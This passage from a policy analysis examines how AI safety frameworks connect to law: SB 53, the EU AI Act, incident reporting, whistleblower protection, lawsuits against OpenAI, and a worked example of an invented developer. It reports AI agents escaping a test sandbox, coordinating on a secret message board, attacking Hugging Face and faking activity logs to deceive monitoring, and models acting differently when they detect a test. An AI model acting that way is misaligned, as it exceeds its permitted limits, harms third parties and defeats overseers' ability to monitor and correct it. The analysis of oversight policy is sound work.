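That part applies only if the models deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a good example of deceiving a developer, if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents.

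The model must also have deceived its developer outside a test designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, so KQED went too far in writing that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test without safety filters encourages a model to get around controls, but nobody had told these models to leave the sandbox or falsify their logs.

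The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the agents had done both. But they were looking for test answers. The state would have to show that their conduct made an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

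There is a reasonable case that OpenAI should have reported the attack, though a court could decide otherwise. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so the Office may not have known about the faked logs. If OpenAI discovered the faked logs only after the attack, its 15 days to report arguably began when it discovered them.

METR's investigation had limits that a public investigation need not have. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. The Attorney General's investigation could examine both.

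New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines, but their definition has the same ambiguity, so their laws would not have settled whether the attack had to be reported. The EU Code covers the attack more clearly because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code's reporting duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, so an attack during an internal test could count. If it did, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office, at least for models it offers in Europe.

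### The amendments OpenAI and legislators wanted

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

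This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it seems to leave out a model that disables its own developer's monitoring and never reaches another company. It might also leave out a model that takes over a website without touching confidential information. OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May, an incident that SB 53 didn't cover either.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request or because important controls failed. Unlike SB 53, it had no exception for evaluations. Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain, because the state would still have had to show that the risk had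 increased.

Wiener still supported SB 53, which he described to KQED as strong but unfinished. In September, he and other lawmakers called for frontier companies to slow down. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in September, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Such an order can't change the statute's definition, which only the legislature can amend.

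There are good reasons not to make the definition too broad. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving developers room to experiment. Under a broad definition, a small office could also miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones, since models under test try to get around restrictions all the time. A better trigger would be a model actually getting past a barrier meant to contain it, or disabling its monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. Companies could briefly report less serious cases once a month.

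### Testing models before release

Government testers can examine a model directly, so they depend less on the company's description of it. In August 2024, the institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025, it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

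The US agreements are voluntary, and President Trump's June 2026 executive order on pre-release access kept that approach. A developer can refuse access without breaking the law, and CAISI has no power to block a release based on its findings.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model and evaluate it if the company's documents do not show whether the company complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office has to give its reasons and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. This power is better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to routine testing before every release.

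Voluntary testing is easier to arrange, and engineers may speak more openly to testers who can help them fix a flaw than to officials who can fine them. CAISI can also draw on government weapons knowledge that companies lack. But a company worried about what testers would find can keep them out. Congress could make access compulsory for the most capable models while keeping CAISI's role cooperative and making a different agency responsible for penalties.

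Apollo Research argues that testing just before release comes too late to catch problems like the attack on Hugging Face. The same argument applies to government testers, so they would also need access during development.

### What employees can tell the authorities

An employee may notice a problem that the company has not reported. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

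A covered employee who is dismissed after making a disclosure only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

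Other employees in California have protection under general labour law if they report a violation of the law, but not necessarily if they report a danger that breaks no law. If a network engineer at OpenAI had noticed the agents' strange traffic in May, the engineer would probably have needed to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law to be protected, because assessing AI risk was not part of the job. State officials later said that the attack wasn't reportable. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the AI law that narrowed who is eligible for protection.

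Illinois's law also has whistleblower protections, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York's RAISE Act has none, but the state's general labour law already protects current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. That labour law may therefore protect the network engineer better than California's AI-specific law does. In the EU, people whose employment contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online reporting tool.

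### Aviation's confidential reporting system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1975, the FAA, which regulates aviation, set up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

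A pilot who descends too early can send NASA a report of what happened. Analysts read each report, contact the pilot if they have questions, and remove identifying details. They add many of the reports to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

In return, the pilot gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

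- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it

The FAA also may not use the reports themselves for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

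The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, so people are willing to use it, and their accounts help explain why mistakes happen. But nobody can tell from the number of reports whether flying is getting safer. If reports of early descents rise from 1,000 to 1,500, there may have been 50% more early descents, or there may have been 10,000 in both years, with pilots reporting 15% of them instead of 10%. NASA does not verify most reports, and people who want immunity have an extra reason to file.

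An AI version could give a developer similar immunity if it promptly reported an accidental breach of its framework. If a software update switched off the developer's weapons classifiers for an hour, the state could waive the fine but still require a fix. It should not waive the fine for a deliberate shutdown or an incident that hurt people. The body that receives the reports should be separate from the one that imposes penalties. Illinois instead sends every incident report to the Attorney General, which may make companies more cautious about what they write.

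### Confidential reports or public ones

The three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to admit an embarrassing mistake. It also keeps detailed reports from criminals, who could use them to get past safeguards. From 2027, California will publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated. As Johnson (2025) points out, the public won't learn which models were involved.

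Reports are much harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks. A report that agents had escaped through a package server would identify OpenAI almost immediately. The state may therefore have to remove so much detail that other developers cannot learn from the incident.

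Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the state's decisions. People could question Snow's reading of SB 53 only because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had publicly described what happened. If OpenAI had only sent the state a confidential report, the public might have first learned of the attack from an anonymous entry in a summary the following year. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but the public also needs a way to judge how the government uses it.

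Aviation deals with this by treating accidents differently from near misses. NASA keeps the identities of pilots who report near misses secret, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes reports that name the airline and the manufacturer. AI regulators could keep minor escapes and classifier failures confidential, but publish a full account that names the company whenever a model harms an outsider or breaks into someone else's systems. They could delay the technical details until developers had fixed the flaw.

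## Safety promises in court under general law

SB 53 probably doesn't make Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) binding, but older laws against deception, negligence and securities fraud apply to voluntary documents too. The California Attorney General reminded AI businesses in 2025 that they must comply with existing state laws, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI under two of them.

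| | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under federal consumer law | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices | Federal Trade Commission | An order to change practices |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and an injury that this failure caused | The injured person | Compensation |
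| Securities fraud | An important false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that investors relied on and that caused their loss | Investors who bought or sold shares; the SEC under somewhat different rules | Compensation or penalties |

### Deception and the privacy cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". When websites began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, the United States had no general privacy law, and most sites did not have to publish a policy. The FTC reasoned that a company that published one and then ignored it was deceiving its customers.

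The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine, including the antidepressant Prozac, and its website promised to respect their privacy. In June 2001 an employee sent subscribers a message that showed all 669 of their email addresses. The disclosure was accidental, but the FTC alleged that the privacy promise was deceptive because Lilly had not trained the employee properly or tested the mailing program. Lilly settled in 2002 without paying a fine. A 20-year order required it to run a security programme and review it in writing every year.

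The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek a fine if the company later violates an FTC order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order could require an AI developer to keep running the safeguards it had advertised, which would amount to a legal duty for that one company to follow its own framework. However, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have rarely reviewed its reasoning.

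A safety promise is specific enough if an outsider could find out whether it was true. "We run weapons classifiers on all public traffic" meets this standard, unlike "we take safety seriously." The promise in Anthropic's RSP to keep classifiers at least as robust as before is fairly specific, because an investigator could compare the old and new ones. The statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause would be very hard to disprove.

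The promise must also matter to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how well it screens questions about biological weapons. Business customers are more likely to care. Gadinis, a corporate law professor at Berkeley, describes trust and predictability as what Anthropic sells to banks, insurers and drugmakers (Gadinis 2026).

### Negligence and the tugs without radios

Suppose a developer switches off its weapons classifiers for a week, and someone uses the model that week to make a toxin. Victims could sue for negligence without showing that the developer had promised them anything. They would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care, that switching off the classifiers was unreasonable, and that the attack would not have happened if they had been on. The developer might reply that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere,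 or that it should not be liable for somebody else's crime.

To decide what was reasonable, courts often look at what other companies in the industry do. A common precaution is probably practical and affordable, so a company that omits it needs to explain why. All twelve frameworks that METR compared describe safeguards for released models, which would be useful evidence against a developer that had no such safeguards.

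But an industry's custom does not settle how much care the law requires. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when two of the barges sank in a storm. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs' owner liable, because a receiver was cheap and would have prevented the loss. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Otherwise, companies in an industry could lower their legal duty by all neglecting the same precaution.

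Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a better classifier costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a $20 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so omitting it would be careless. If it lowers the probability by only 0.01 points, it prevents $2 million and the developer could reasonably do without it. Nobody can currently tell which figure is right, so a court would probably rely more on custom than Hand did.

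A published framework could help a developer in court by showing that it had studied the risk, matched its competitors' safeguards and followed its own plan. It could also hurt the developer's case, because a company that has described how its model might help a terrorist can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen this. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that jurors should have seen a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. It reasoned that such rules reflect an informed judgement about which precautions are practical. Breaking them does not prove negligence, because an organisation may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so a developer can strengthen its framework after an accident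 without admitting fault.

Causation is easier to argue when the claimant can point to particular conversations and warnings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. Her claims include negligence and failure to warn. Causation would be harder to argue after a biological attack, because the victims might not know which model the attacker had used.

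### When investors can sue

Investors can sue for fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers private share sales as well as stock market trades. The statement they sue over must be misleading and material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Vague safety language often fails the materiality test because investors do not price shares based on general expressions of good intent.

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's code of conduct, and its share price fell. Investors argued that the published code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code set out how employees should behave and did not guarantee that they all would. An AI developer could make the same argument about much of its safety framework.

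Lawsuits over statements about a company's actual safety record have been more successful. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, investors alleged that the company had misled them about safety, including through its published injury rate. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. An AI company's statement that its classifiers screened all traffic last year is more like Massey's published injury rate than Hewlett-Packard's code.

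The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. The law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover these offerings.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A safety claim therefore carries more legal risk in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, than in the RSP. In the founders' letter, quoted by Gadinis, the company says it held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue". This is a statement about past conduct, and buyers could sue if it were materially false.

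Anthropic is more cautious about the future. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a release process in which a team analyses each model's ability to assist cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and may delay or restrict a model based on the results. This commits Anthropic to an analysis but not to any particular response. The separate RSP identifies who makes the final decision.

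Risk warnings take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Gadinis adds that the company admits its monitoring does not cover all deployments and that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. Such warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that they were not told about the risks.

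But a company risks liability if it describes a problem as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court revived the investors' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. If Anthropic's classifiers had already failed seriously, a warning that they "could" fail might mislead investors.

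Shareholders have less power to enforce the safety mission itself. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. However, Anthropic's directors have some protection if they delay a profitable model. Gadinis cites a July 2026 Delaware ruling that directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, must balance shareholders' profits against other people's interests.

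### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under that law, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. The state also relies on the public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a considerable number of people.

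In the complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its internal policies. Breaking an internal policy can help show that a public assurance was false, though it is not deceptive in itself. The state also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable.

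According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or opening summary. It could still become relevant, because a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law. California courts have allowed private claimants to sue on this basis even when the other statute gave them no right to sue. A customer who lost money because a developer broke its framework might have a claim, although only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53.

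The state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation, but courts can find far more violations than that in one case. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

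OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the Attorney General. The allegations are unproven, and the case is still at the pleading stage. Defendants normally have 30 days after being served to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

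The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim, at least if the assurances were as specific as the state alleges. A false assurance would still be false even though other laboratories have the same problem. For the nuisance claim, the state has to connect an attack on one company to the public at large. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is a small basis for a public nuisance claim. The state argues that future incidents could endanger almost any computer connected to the internet, but a judge may require more than the possibility of future harm.

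### What lawsuits add and where they fall short

General law can apply to developers and incidents that AI statutes don't cover, and judges can order a company to hand over documents it would not give to a regulator. A state can also combine many claims in one suit. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

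Courts usually act slowly and only after something has gone wrong. Hand's judgment came four years after the barges sank. Compensation may also be inadequate for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less if it could never pay for the damage.

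People who merely face a risk generally can't sue for negligence, so prevention depends largely on public enforcers. Those enforcers need technical staff, and Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, seeking court orders before harm occurs. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may argue that they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources to deal with the companies' conduct, an argument the state's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case about a doctors' association.

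Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, so candour about risk can also get a company sued. Anthropic tells investors that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more than "less transparent competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). These risks add to the pressure SB 53 already puts on companies to make vaguer promises. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, but not to promise any particular safeguard.

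## A complete link between framework and law, worked through for one developer

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one, and it sells access in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It has signed the EU Code of Practice and uses a single framework everywhere, in which it promises that two employees must approve every transfer of unreleased model weights out of secure storage. Researchers complain about the delays, so on Monday 14 December 2026 Larkfield's management decides that one approval is enough.

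### Relaxing the safeguard

In California, Larkfield can be fined if its engineers move to one approval while its framework still requires two, because it has then broken its own framework. It avoids this breach if it amends the framework first, even on the same day. The change is probably "material", a term SB 53 does not define, so Larkfield must publish the new text and a justification by 13 January. It does not have to notify any official. Until it publishes, people may rely on a security promise that it has already dropped. The Attorney General could call the outdated text misleading, but the case would be hard to win because the statute gives companies 30 days to publish changes.

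Of the four places, only the EU requires Larkfield to tell an official about the change. Larkfield must send the AI Office the new version within five business days, by 21 December, and log what it changed and why. It must also ensure that its security still meets the Code's minimum goal. If Larkfield relied on the second approval in its model report to argue that nobody could steal the weights, it must update that report too.

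New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). If Larkfield waited until January to weaken its rule, it would have to justify the change in New York as well. By acting in December, it has the weaker rule in place before the duties begin and only has to describe it "in detail". Illinois's framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

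Nobody outside the company can block the change in advance. New York and Illinois expressly give private people no right to sue under their laws, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the fine. The public can report safety incidents in all three states, but a weaker safeguard is not an incident, and officials have to review only the reports that developers send. In the EU, companies that build products on Larkfield's model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert. The Commission could then investigate and require better security.

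| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | No, from 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| What Larkfield must change | Framework | Framework | Framework | Framework, and possibly the model report |
| Whom it must tell | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
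| Who can veto the change in advance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who checks the practice | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | A yearly auditor | The AI Office, if it investigates |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $600 million |

### The largest possible fines

The European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover:

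$$0.03 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$600\text{ million}$$

A $600 million fine is 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. Larkfield takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* mentions a lower European limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading answers to regulators, but that limit covers answers to national authorities. Misleading the AI Office about a general-purpose model can bring a fine of the full 3%.

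Larkfield owes California no penalty if it amends its framework first and publishes the change on time. The Commission could still fine Larkfield if one approval left the weights without adequate protection.

If Larkfield's engineers had made 200 transfers with a single approval before the amendment, California's maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court counted them as one violation and $200 million if it counted each transfer separately.

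### Minimum content set by law

A full mechanism would first need a minimum standard that Larkfield could not remove by amending its framework. A legislature could require two approvals for every transfer of unreleased weights. This rule would be easy to enforce, but companies might have to keep following it after engineers had found a better safeguard, such as hardware that never releases the weights.

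Americans for Responsible Innovation's November 2025 proposal for a federal law would give an agency the job instead. Standards could set minimum safety measures based on industry practice, and the agency could change which elements a framework must contain. This is more flexible than writing the requirements into the statute, but the agency would need security specialists.

Legislators could also require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety and security. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December, would do this, along with much stricter measures such as limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB*, though he would have thought it too risky a year earlier. A spending rule is easy to check against a company's accounts, but Larkfield could follow it and still spend the money badly.

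In 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal law with flexible minimum standards that could adapt as the industry agreed on best practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks and finds that Anthropic's proposal is the only one without security measures. A law based on that proposal might not have covered Larkfield's change.

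*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology. That objection is weaker against rules requiring access controls, which banks and armies have used for decades.

The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues counts a related choice, how detailed frameworks should be, among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. More detail would help even without a legal minimum, because Larkfield could not quietly drop the second approval if its framework had to state how many people approve a transfer.

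### A public right to object

Braithwaite wanted outside groups to comment on a company's rules before an agency approved them. For AI, the simplest version would be a comment period, in which Larkfield would publish its proposed change and anyone could respond before it took effect. A less burdensome version would let people complain afterwards and require an agency to answer within a fixed time. The most powerful version would let people sue, but it would expose companies to weak claims, and New York and Illinois both rejected it.

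Openness can weaken security. If Larkfield announces that a single employee can now release its weights, thieves learn that they need to bribe only one person. The public notice could therefore state only that Larkfield wants to loosen an internal control on its weights, while the agency and a few cleared outsiders see the details. These outsiders should include people who do not depend on AI companies for work, because otherwise the right to object would have little value for the changes that matter most.

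### Control of later changes

California lets developers give notice after they change a framework. A stricter law could require notice before the change, or require the agency to approve it. Requiring approval protects the public most but takes the most staff, and it would also delay good changes. If Anthropic had waited 30 days for a decision on each of the four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that followed version 3.0, it would have spent 120 of the 134 days between February and July 2026 waiting.

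A better rule would treat changes that strengthen safeguards differently from changes that weaken them. Larkfield could add a third approval immediately but would have to wait 30 days before removing the second. In an emergency, such as when a control stops engineers from fixing a dangerous fault, Larkfield could act immediately and explain why within two days.

This rule may discourage a company from trying new safeguards, because it could not easily drop them later. The law could let the company label a safeguard as a trial with an end date, as long as the trial adds to existing safeguards rather than replacing them. Many changes would also be hard to classify. If Larkfield replaced the second employee with software, it could plausibly claim that the safeguard was now stronger, so someone outside the company would have to decide.

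### Independent checking

An auditor could test Larkfield's safeguard by trying to move a dummy file with only one approval. Under the Illinois law, up to a year might pass before anyone tried. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies, where they could notice a change within days. These auditors would cost more and might come to identify with the company they audit.

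CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have taken another approach, using independent verification organisations. Government testers are also an option. CAISI, the federal testing centre, added voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Its work covers models before release, so it would probably not learn how many people approve a transfer of weights.

The supply of auditors is a problem for all of these. SB 53's deleted audit clause was to start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CSIS worries that legal duties and penalties for evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations. Illinois has mostly avoided this because its penalties apply only to developers. A full mechanism would also have to change who chooses and pays the auditors,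 as the experiment in Gujarat did.

### Graduated sanctions

A $1 million fine is too small to worry Larkfield, but taking its model off the European market would be too harsh for one missing approval. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that regulators should start with persuasion and impose increasingly harsh penalties if the company does not cooperate.

The regulator could first warn Larkfield and give it 14 days to restore the safeguard. After that, it could fine Larkfield 0.01% of its yearly turnover ($2 million) for each day of delay. The total would reach the European maximum of $600 million after 300 days. If Larkfield hid the problem or refused to fix it, the regulator could stop it from using or selling the model until the weights were secure.

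American legislators have been moving away from strong penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a legislative analysis. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of high-risk models, but CSIS notes that the final text does not. CSIS thinks the case for a power to block such releases is getting stronger. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. No American authority could have required this, and a competitor with the same model might have released it to everyone.

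Anthropic's position has become stricter. Its 2025 proposal would have punished companies for lying about whether they followed their frameworks, so Larkfield could have admitted to breaking its framework and paid nothing. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases.

Because larger fines also encourage vaguer promises, legislators should set minimum content before they raise the fines, or at least at the same time.

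### A route from findings to rules

Suppose that three developers relax the same control and thieves steal weights from one of them. Lawmakers and the other two developers should learn from that theft without waiting for more. Existing American laws mostly rely on reports to legislators, and the legislatures in California, New York and Illinois can ignore the advice they receive. California's Department of Technology advises only on which models and developers the law should cover. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law from 2028, and Illinois's agency can do the same from 2029.

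Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Better evidence helps only if someone can act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks California can probably update its law when necessary, since its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It thinks Congress could take years to update a federal law, so it wants a federal agency with the power to update the requirements.

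Such a power moves decisions from elected legislators to officials. An earlier version of SB 53 tried to avoid this for smaller developers. The Attorney General would have told the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but could not have brought them under the law without the legislature's authorisation. CSIS describes this as slower but more democratic than the EU's system, in which officials can designate a smaller model directly. A reasonable compromise would let an agency strengthen a minimum safeguard immediately, with the change lapsing after a year unless the legislature confirmed it.

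### Larkfield under the full mechanism

With all six parts in place, Larkfield would file its proposal on 14 December and keep using two approvals while it waited. A security researcher might object that, under the proposal, one bribed employee could steal the model. The agency would compare the proposal with the legal minimum, which might require two independent controls but not two people. Larkfield could then replace the second employee with software that checks each transfer against a list of permitted destinations, giving its researchers faster approvals while keeping two controls against theft.

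Six months later, an auditor tries 20 times to send a dummy file to a forbidden destination and succeeds twice. Larkfield gets 14 days to repair the software but takes 24, so it pays $20 million for the ten extra days. The agency warns other developers that use similar software and adds the auditor's test to the minimum requirements.

This would be more expensive than California's system for everyone involved. Larkfield would have to prepare filings and wait for answers, and the agency would need people who understood the software. Officials would still have to make some difficult judgements, such as whether two automated controls are independent if the same team wrote both.

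### Where the nine frameworks agree and differ

Larkfield would prefer to do all this once, with a single document. CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks suggests that much of it could be the same everywhere, since all nine call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The nine are the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments, Anthropic's 2025 proposal and six state bills. Three of the bills became law, California's SB 1047 was vetoed, and those in Massachusetts and Michigan are pending.

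They disagree much more about what the framework has to cover:

| | The three state laws | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Can officials add a smaller model? | No | Yes |
| Main risks | Weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and other risks to society |
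| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Also harm to individuals, infrastructure, fundamental rights and the environment |
| Outside assessment | Required only in Illinois | Required, with exceptions |

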